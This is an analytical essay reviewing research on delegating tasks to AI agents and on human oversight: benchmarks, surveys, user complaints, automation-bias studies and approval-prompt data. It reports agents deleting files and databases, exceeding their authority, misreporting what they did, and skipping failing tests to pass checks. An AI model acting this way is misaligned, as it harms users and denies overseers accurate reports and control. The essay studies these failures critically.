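The finding about deletion is weak evidence that people are careless. Only three of the 16 tasks were deletions, all in an application built for the experiment, where removing the wrong user harmed nobody. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the effect of each operation can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue. The number of chat messages is also a crude measure of delegation. A cautious student who asks to see a post before telling the assistant to delete it sends two messages, so appears to delegate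 more than one who asks for the deletion immediately.

All the participants were students working in a single application with one small, fast model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People who find software difficult might gain more from an assistant, and more people might use the assistant if it ran on a better model.

Dizon and colleagues recorded effort and time but not accuracy, which matters at least as much to someone deciding whether to delegate. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) reports accuracy on tasks in complex visual software. People got every task right when a system guided them inside the interface while they did the work themselves, and 91.7% right with a chat assistant. They were also faster with the guidance, taking about 182 seconds per task compared with 242 with the chat assistant. An autonomous agent got 79.2% right. The agent seems to have worked without a participant, so its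 score is for full automation rather than for a person who delegates and then checks the result. Still, the guidance results show that AI can help people while they carry out the steps themselves.

### What people say they want to keep

In surveys, most people want AI to do part of a task but not all of it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios about everyday uses of agents, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

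People chose "none" in 16% of their answers, "the entire amount" in 15%, and something in between in the rest. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication tasks, which averaged about 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support, at 1.5.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. They also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted to delegate less if they worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling. A better agent wouldn't remove this worry, because someone who enjoys writing would lose that pleasure even if the software wrote well.

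Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would like the AI to do the task. The paper describes a recurring preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while the person keeps the important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The paper's counts support this preference less strongly than its discussion suggests. People asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result in 48% of usable answers, but they explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did in only 8.8%. Some people may have taken approval for granted, since the question didn't mention it.

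An older survey found an even stronger wish to stay in charge. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, proposed that four factors explain which tasks people will delegate:

- Motivation is how much a person enjoys the task, values it or wants to master it.
- Difficulty covers the effort and expertise the task needs, and whether it calls for creativity or social skill.
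- Risk is the chance and cost of failure, and whether someone has to answer for it.
- Trust is confidence in the AI's ability, its fit with the person's values and, in part, its ability to explain itself.

In one survey, online workers gave about a thousand ratings of 100 tasks, choosing between no AI, AI that assists, AI that leads with human help, and full automation. They most often chose to have the person lead and the AI assist. No task had an average rating that amounted to full automation. But each version of the survey had only about five ratings per task, and the respondents were imagining systems far weaker than the agents of 2026.

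People also disagreed a great deal, especially about tasks they would otherwise do themselves. Two of the most divisive were cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. Students in the Dizon experiment also differed widely, so an average preference for a task may describe few people.

### Why stated caution and behaviour may differ

The surveys and the experiment conflict less than they seem to, because willingness to delegate did not closely follow risk in either. Survey respondents seemed to want to keep control, while students in the experiment delegated deletions as readily as lookups. In their survey, however, Lubars and Tan found no significant correlation between risk and the wish to delegate. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, neither privacy concerns nor the effect on other people's well-being predicted the answers once the analysis accounted for trust and the other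 factors. Trust may hide some of the effect of risk, though, since a person who thinks a task is dangerous may report trusting AI less with it.

Some of the gap probably comes from the difference between imagining a task and doing it. Survey respondents can say they want to approve every important action without having to do the checking, but a student with three tasks left has to give time and attention to each check, which may not prevent any harm. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) makes the related criticism that delegation research mostly records stated preferences, which may not match the decisions people make in the moment.

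Differences between the settings could also have contributed to the different results. Survey respondents considered their own health and money, whereas the students were deleting invented records, and the experimenters had told them the assistant could do the tasks. A fairer test would give people an agent with access to their own files and compare what they said beforehand with what they did.

A person's preference about delegating a whole task also doesn't cover most of the decisions she delegates. She can sensibly decide to let an agent handle her files without having a view on the dozens of smaller decisions involved.

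### What an instruction leaves open

An instruction rarely specifies an action completely. The agent has to decide at least the scope of the job, how to do it and when to stop.

Suppose a manager tells an agent to "tidy up the project folder". The agent could sort the files into subfolders, and she could move them back if she disliked the result. It could move everything more than a year old into an archive, where nothing would be lost but colleagues might not think to look. Or it could delete the old drafts, which nobody could undo without a backup. All three would leave a tidier folder, and a new human assistant might have chosen any of them.

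If the manager did the job by hand, she would face these choices one at a time, as with the inactive accounts. When she delegates, she has to make them in advance or leave them to the agent. She can rule out the worst interpretation by adding "don't delete anything", but only if she thinks of it. If she tried to settle every detail, she would write something close to a script and lose much of the benefit of delegating.

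A precise goal can still leave the means open. In November 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The meaning of "renumber" leaves little room for dispute, but the request did not specify what the agent could do to the files in the process. Baude got the files back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*) that the agent couldn't reach.

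Two benchmarks from 2026 measured what agents do with incomplete instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and left out or blurred one kind of information at a time: the goal (the result the user wants), the context (the information needed to produce it), or the constraints (the limits on what the agent may do). They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives the results for complete instructions and for instructions with one kind of information missing.

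| Missing from the instructions | Agent finished the task | Agent kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents usually failed to finish when the instructions left out the goal, so a user would have noticed that something was wrong. When the instructions left out the constraints, the agents almost always did something the user would not have allowed. But they finished as often as with full instructions, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would not have noticed.

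The 4.7% sounds worse than it is, because Huang and colleagues scored the agents against rules that nobody had told them and deliberately supplied tools that would break those rules. The agents could have asked, but with three of the four harnesses they asked for information in only about one in ten of the runs with incomplete instructions. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if every question had received a full answer, only 3.2% of the runs with missing constraints would have succeeded, because the agents asked so rarely.

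Agents also guess which object the user means. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 69 kinds of task in running software systems, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do.

Agents' accuracy depended most on how clearly the request identified the target. When the request named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and did no more than necessary. When the request used a phrase like "the old one" that matched several things, this fell to 9%, and the agent acted on a wrong target in 75% of such runs. Agents could often work out a vaguely worded action if the target was clear, but they could not reliably infer a missing target from the surroundings.

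Agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The students in the Dizon experiment were no more hesitant about deletions. If both results hold outside the laboratory, users may delegate destructive requests, and agents may carry them out, without either hesitating.

Ji and colleagues tested fairly small models that are now well behind the best, and they switched off approval prompts, so their figures don't predict how often accidents happen in normal use. The share of runs in which an agent stopped to ask also ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%, depending on the combination of model and harness. But they cite a real accident, the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent that was reportedly working on a test version of a system deleted the company's live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental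 businesses that relied on them.

### What users complain about

Benchmarks test for failures that researchers have thought of. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for failures that users had noticed. They searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and found 4,367 that described an "agentic delegation failure", in which an agent carries out a task differently from what the user expected. They excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable enough, such as when it couldn't solve a coding problem.

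Their classification, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. Many posts described more than one failure, so the shares below are out of 6,623 separate failures.

| Group | Share | Example from a user's post |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time | 29.0% | An agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Not following instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else |
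| Misreporting what it did or could do | 17.3% | The agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but had missed one |
| Misjudging the limits of its authority | 15.7% | The user wanted only advice, and the agent rewrote the text |
| Breaking social norms | 6.8% | The agent gave wrong answers with complete confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
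| Meeting the measure but missing the point | 1.9% | Told to make failing tests pass, the agent marked them to be skipped |

Several of these groups match gaps in the instruction. The agent that rewrote the text went beyond the scope, the one that skipped the tests used a method the user would have rejected, and the one in a loop had no workable stopping point. But a user who approves a plan and gets something else has stated her wishes clearly, so a better instruction might not have helped. And if the agent misreports what it did, the user loses the evidence she needs to correct it.

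Mittal and colleagues don't treat these shares as measures of how common the failures are. People post about experiences that annoy or surprise them, and the communities in the study were largely about coding. One devoted to Claude supplied 46% of the posts that described failures. The model that sorted the posts was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample. The 4,367 posts are 2.7% of the total, but this is not a failure rate, because many posts have nothing to do with a particular task.

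Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents to find out how often people had met each kind of failure. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories. How often participants had experienced a kind of failure was unrelated to its share of the failures on Reddit. For example, flattery and needless apology made up 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 people who rated that category had experienced it. Participants' memory was an equally poor guide to how common a failure was. When first asked for an example without any prompting, only half described a specific delegation failure, and nobody mentioned flattery.

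Participants rated each failure for how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. The categories they considered more serious tended to be those they expected to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the 23 categories. They rated bypassing security controls and exposing information as the most serious. They worried much less about an agent asking too many questions, which is annoying but easy to notice.

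This pattern is plausible and worrying, but it rests on opinions about scenarios, with only 14 to 17 people rating each category. Nobody tested whether users actually missed the serious failures. People may also have judged a failure to be more serious because it sounded hidden. Users can't report a failure they never noticed, so the survey probably undercounts hidden ones. People also overlook visible errors, so a failure can go unnoticed without being hidden.

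Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned from experience how to deal with it. But the survey recruited frequent users, so it would have missed people who gave up on agents after a bad failure, and those who remained may have had milder failures. Either way, this difference is another reason to expect surveys of hypothetical tasks to make people sound more cautious than they are.

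The posts and answers also show that some of the saved effort goes into checking, correcting or redoing the agent's work. One Reddit user reported that watching and correcting an agent took several times longer than doing the work themselves. A survey participant discarded everything an agent had done and made the change by hand. The participant now reviews every change instead of trusting the agent's summary, but rated the failure as only slightly serious.

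### Delegation regret

Users can object to what an agent did even when the result is good. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) calls this delegation regret. The user understands what the agent did and accepts that it acted competently, but wishes it had asked first.

They distinguish this from two better-known problems. In a trust violation, the software produces a wrong or harmful result. In an automation surprise, a term from aviation, the software does something its operator doesn't understand, even if the action is correct. Better accuracy helps with trust violations and clearer explanations help with automation surprises, but neither would satisfy a user who thinks she should have made the decision herself.

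Pochampally and colleagues developed the idea from a study of 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave it five tasks: find a tuition deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two days of work, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. The documents were fictional and the email went to a test account.

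OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Their trust was also lowest for the email, at 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 for the other tasks. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking.

Yet sending the email was part of the task. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send it once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first, in case they wanted to add or remove something. When the student gave that instruction, there was no wording yet to approve. People who write an email themselves usually approve both the wording and the sending when they press send, so they may not realise that these are separate decisions until an agent separates them.

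Pochampally and colleagues argue that irreversibility and visibility to other people mattered more than high stakes. They point to the assignment check, which had the highest stakes but low demand for approval. This comparison doesn't really test their claim, because the agent only identified a file and the student still had to decide whether to submit it. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways at once and that the study can't separate the effects of those differences.

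Some of the dissatisfaction may also have been about the email's quality. Students rated its success at 3.70 on average, while the other four tasks scored between 4.30 and 4.80. The researchers also inferred regret from comments that combined approval of the result with discomfort about the action, rather than measuring it directly.

The planning task is a cleaner example because it didn't involve messaging anyone else. Students liked the schedules, but eight of the 20 were surprised that OpenClaw had also saved the schedule as a file. One student complained that it had not mentioned the file. An unwanted file is easy to delete, so these students could not have been reacting to irreversible harm. They had asked for a schedule and expected the agent to leave their folder alone.

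Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with one agent whose design made the complaint about the email likely. Pochampally and colleagues expect people to react more strongly when the accounts and consequences are real, which is reasonable for a first experience. Regret might also fade as people learn what an agent will do, or they might start to write instructions that rule it out. The students used OpenClaw for less than an hour, which is too short to show whether either would happen.

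## Why do people miss errors in work they have handed over?

Users can object to what an agent did only if they notice it. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have used flight and process-control simulators to study why people overlook automated systems' mistakes. They have found that people check less when automation does part of a job, especially when they are also doing something else, and that telling them to check makes little difference. Researchers disagree about how much people are to blame for this, since nobody can check everything.

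Researchers use two overlapping terms. Complacency is checking automation less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is following a wrong automated cue, or missing a problem because the automation did not flag it.

Suppose the administrator asks for a list of inactive accounts before the agent deletes any. The list shows that one account was logged into yesterday, but she approves the list anyway. This is an error of commission, because she followed a wrong recommendation despite having evidence against it. Or suppose the agent marks accounts that run services so that she can keep them, but misses the one that runs the nightly backup. If she doesn't notice it herself, she makes an error of omission.

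### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) established complacency as a measurable effect. In the experiment, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

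For some participants, the automated routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For the others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse than the second at detecting malfunctions the routine missed. A likely reason is that people with the changing routine kept seeing new evidence that they had to check for malfunctions themselves.

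In a version of the experiment where watching the system was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So the malfunctions were easy enough to see, but participants missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

Pattie Maes argued for agents because people have too much to do, and a person who gives a task to an agent usually turns to another task or another agent instead of watching. In the laboratory, people became complacent when they had other tasks to do at the same time, which is the normal situation when they delegate. But we can't tell from a half-hour session on a simulator how large the effect would be in an office.

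### Errors with an aid and without one

A missed fault means little unless we know how many faults people would have missed without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, made that comparison with a simulated flight task. The psychologist Linda Skitka described the experiment in full in her final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*

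Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed others when a gauge entered a red zone. Half also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

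Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauge or map would have shown that each was wrong. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between the groups should cause alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better over the whole experiment. The table shows the average number of correct responses; the 6.0 is calculated by subtraction from the reported totals.

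| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about six fewer on the 12 events it got wrong. They would have been better off without it if a mistake on one of those 12 did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on a routine event. The experiment gave all 100 events the same weight, but in a real cockpit, mistakes on events like those 12 might well do more damage.

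On average, the students underestimated the aid. Its event announcements and its instructions were each right 94% of the time, but the students put both figures at about 82%. Overestimating the software therefore can't fully explain why people miss its errors. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though they reported this feeling afterwards and may have been explaining their own mistakes.

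The aid also didn't make the work feel easier or measurably improve the students' steering. If checking less freed some of their attention, the experiment doesn't show what they used it for.

### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed that complacency and automation bias both arise from how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks pays less attention to one that automation seems to be handling and checks its raw information less often. If the automation fails silently, the person makes an error of omission. If it gives a wrong recommendation, the person has less evidence against it and may make an error of commission by following it.

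Researchers previously treated automation bias mainly as a bias in judgement, in which a person has all the evidence but gives the computer's opinion too much weight. According to the attention account, much of the problem arises before the person has gathered the evidence.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this by recording what people looked at. They had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could verify the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each stayed visible for only ten seconds, so the clicks show fairly well what each student had consulted.

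The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly, then gave one wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. These students had already been checking less while the aid was right, looking at 49% of the values they needed to verify the first nine diagnoses, compared with 89% for the students who caught the error.

This fits the attention account well, but not completely. About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every value needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong, though the study was so small that this is only three or four people.

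Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a later version of the same simulation and concluded that errors of commission can arise in three ways. Some people don't gather all the information. Others see that it contradicts the aid but discount it. Others call up the contradictory information but pay too little attention to take it in, which Manzey and colleagues compare to looking without seeing.

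An administrator checking the list of accounts might never scroll across to the login dates. She might see yesterday's date and assume that the agent knows something she doesn't, such as that the login was automatic. Or she might look down the column and notice nothing. A record of what was on her screen would show whether the dates were displayed, but not whether she missed yesterday's date or saw it and deferred to the agent. The reason for the error matters for design, because a prominent login column helps someone who hasn't looked but does little for someone who has looked and deferred to the agent.

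Experts make these errors too. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both improved the pilots' decisions when they were right. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed advice that contradicted what they could feel from the aircraft's movements. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response.

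More automation may not always make this worse. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave students one of three aids. The first diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. Students showed complacency and automation bias with all three, and neither depended on how much the aid did.

### Why practice and instructions help little

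Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice with a system does not overcome complacency, and that neither training people nor telling them to check the system prevents automation bias.

People who use a reliable system mostly learn from practice that checking is unnecessary. If an agent gets 99 lists of accounts right, an administrator who verifies each one gets the same results as one who doesn't, but spends more time. By the hundredth list, nothing in their experience except the warning they started with gives either of them a reason to check.

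Telling people to check an aid's work does not remove the other tasks competing for their attention. Skitka tested several versions of this instruction with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on a shorter form of the flight task. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. She told a third group to verify and also explained errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half of the students in every group, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with each of the aid's instructions.

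Neither the order to verify nor the word on the screen reliably reduced errors. Only the briefing about the errors helped. Students who received it followed, on average, 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could verify and 3.31 for those told they must. The briefing had no effect on errors of omission.

The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives the student something to check. A student who remembers the briefing may look at the gauge before pressing the button. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts the student to check, so to catch it the student has to keep looking at the gauges while steering, even when everything seems fine. The word "Verify" came with every instruction, right or wrong, so it did not help students decide which ones to check.

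In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone. One student flew while the other watched the same display and worked through multiplication problems. People often put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it, but the experiment doesn't show whether this happened or whether the multiplication kept the second student busy.

People are more likely to notice an aid's errors if they have already experienced some than if they have only been warned about them. Bahner and colleagues told all their students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two faults during training. When it first missed a fault in the main session, about 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had already experienced misses. At the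 next miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first one.

Students who had seen the aid miss faults looked at the system more often when no alarm was sounding, but they did not verify the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and they accepted the wrong diagnosis as often as the other students did. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more between alarms. People seem to learn which part of an automated aid has failed them and keep relying on the rest.

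Users also have to find out that the software failed. During training, the experimenters reviewed the students' records of faults with them after each exercise, but somebody who uses an agent at work often gets no such feedback. If the agent deletes the wrong account and nobody complains for a month, the administrator spends that month believing the job was done well. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected behaviour more strongly than good experience with the aid did, but this can help only when users discover the failures.

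### How much checking is enough?

Everything so far assumes that people who miss errors check too little. The human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed fault can't prove this. A person with several tasks can't watch everything at once, so they will miss some faults even if they divide their attention as well as possible. To call someone complacent, a researcher has to know how often that person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

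When one of Skitka's gauges went into the red zone, it returned to normal after 10 seconds if the student did nothing. A student who glanced at it every 10 seconds would see every event, while one who glanced every 20 seconds would see about half. But the first student would have to look away from the target twice as often. If almost all events come with an announcement, looking every 20 seconds may be sensible, but the student will still miss some of the unannounced ones.

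Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacency" did harm. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". An investigator who writes "complacency" in an accident report may also not ask why the system made checking so laborious.

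Students with and without the aid faced the same six events, so comparing them shows that the aid caused the extra misses. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because students without an aid had to watch every gauge closely, while students with one had good reason to watch less. The errors of commission are harder to excuse, since each wrong instruction named the thing to check. But students were right to follow 94% of the instructions, so they could defend skipping some of the checks.

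Bahner and colleagues came closer to meeting the objection by measuring checking directly instead of inferring it from a missed fault. For each diagnosis, they listed in advance the values a person would need to see to verify it, then compared that list with what the students consulted. On average, students looked at 60% of the values, despite a warning to cross-check.

Full verification is still not quite the right standard, because the students had two side tasks and the aid had been correct every time, so even a perfectly rational operator might have skipped some values. Settling that would require assigning values to the effort of each check and the harm of each missed fault.

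*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) models how to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculated which had the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, as the complacency account predicts. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make it worse as people get used to a system that works. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance. Their conclusion depends on the costs they assigned in the model, as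 any such calculation must, but it seriously challenges the usual reading of the flight-simulator experiments.

The experiments therefore support the claim that people using automation miss errors they would otherwise have caught. They give much weaker support to the claim that these people are careless. The difference matters to whoever designs the agent, because if the administrator who lost her backup account was already dividing her attention sensibly, asking her to be more careful will only make her neglect something else.

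### What approval prompts catch

Approval prompts seem to avoid the problem of silent failures, because the user doesn't have to remember to look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) has the best available figures on how well this works. The post announced that the company's programming agent would no longer ask for each permission by default.

Users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic took the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

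The 97% approval rate can't show this by itself, because most prompts ask for something harmless. Suppose 20 prompts in 10,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only those and approve 99.8%, while someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. The real users' 97% would mean 300 rejections, which could include all 20 dangerous prompts or none of them.

The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A user can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, wants a smaller change or has just remembered a requirement, and these reasons have little to do with danger. A plan also contains the kind of decision that people regret leaving to an agent. She may well read plans more carefully than commands, but the difference between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how much more carefully.

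To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Once in each session, the text of an ordinary permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The automated check Anthropic was introducing to replace the prompts blocked far more. If people caught dangerous prompts at the same rate in ordinary use, they would let through about 17 of the 20 in the example.

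Testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like the effect of habit or fatigue, and it resembles the decline that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found after 20 minutes. Shorter sessions would help only a little, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

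Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline was measured across different people at different points, rather than in the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random point. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were also more likely to reach the fiftieth, some of the decline would come from differences between testers rather than from time spent working.

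The test may also exaggerate how careless people are at work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose. Approving a destructive command there was a bit like deleting the wrong user in the experiment by Dizon and colleagues, which hurt nobody. A programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive than usual.

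Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was defending a decision to stop asking users by default. An independent replication would therefore be useful, preferably with people working on their own projects. But Anthropic's interest gives little reason to doubt that prompts work badly. The testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so a programmer who caught four times as many would still miss nearly half.

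Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about some kind of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of these people may have been working on disposable copies, where that is safe, and others were presumably tired of approving prompts.

### How developers check their agents

Experienced users may rely on forms of oversight other than approval prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used programming agents at work, 12 of them daily. They found that the developers did much of their checking before the agent started or after it had finished.

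Before a task, developers wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, broke the job into small pieces and worked out a plan with the agent. Afterwards, they reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its reasoning. When they did look, they usually just glanced at it or were checking something that seemed odd, such as a task that was taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers watched so little partly because the tasks were small, which made it easier to wait for the result.

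Reviewing the agent's code was hard work. Developers found code they had not written slower to read, and there was a lot of it. Each time they asked for a correction, they felt they had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. One developer spent quite a while working out where to make a tiny change, something like a font size. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts developers used to cope.

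Some developers judged the plan instead of the code, assuming that if they had agreed a good plan, the agent had followed it. This may be one reason why Claude Code's users reject so many plans, since a developer who means to skim the code later has to raise objections while reviewing the plan. But the agents in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected often departed from what the user had approved.

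Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. This is a well-established practice, though several of them said that it depends on the quality of the tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. But developers often let the agent write or edit the tests too, and it may then skip the ones that fail, as one agent in those Reddit posts did.

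A third shortcut was to skim. Developers looked over function names, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they asked it to draw. Skimming can reveal a missing component or a function that doesn't belong, but it is much less likely to reveal a wrong condition in the middle of a function. The summary and diagram also come from the agent whose work the developer is checking.

Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another accepted what the model said when working with a library they had never used. Someone who can't tell good Go from bad can miss an error even when they read every line carefully.

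One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if their answers agreed. Models trained on similar material may well make the same mistakes, in which case agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read, not as laziness. At first, one of the researchers saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as a way of coping. Moray and Inagaki's objection also applies here. Reading every line of a throwaway prototype would be a poor use of a developer's time, and several participants did check prototypes less than code that other systems depended on. One developer who worked on such code read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on the developer to know exactly how it worked.

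The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because nobody compared the developers' reviews with the code. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 were describing their work from memory. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now take on jobs that would take a person a day or more, which makes a full review more work and the shortcuts harder to avoid.

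## Do users come to trust software as much as it deserves?

Skipping a full review makes sense when the agent's work is nearly always right and a mistake would do little harm. To recognize those cases, users have to trust the agent about as much as it deserves. In recent experiments, people followed a language model's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones, and usually felt confident about it. It is less clear whether people get better at judging when to trust an agent as they gain experience, because the largest study of experienced users did not record how often the agent was wrong.

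### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior. Trust makes it more likely, but other factors also affect it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still steer by hand because switching it on takes too long. An administrator with four hundred accounts to clear by five o'clock may rely on an agent she doesn't trust much.

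In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two errors in relying on automation. Misuse, which includes complacency, is relying on automation when one shouldn't, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. An administrator who goes back to deleting accounts by hand because a chatbot once got a date wrong may also be guilty of disuse. She loses an afternoon, but such cases are rarely reported in the news.

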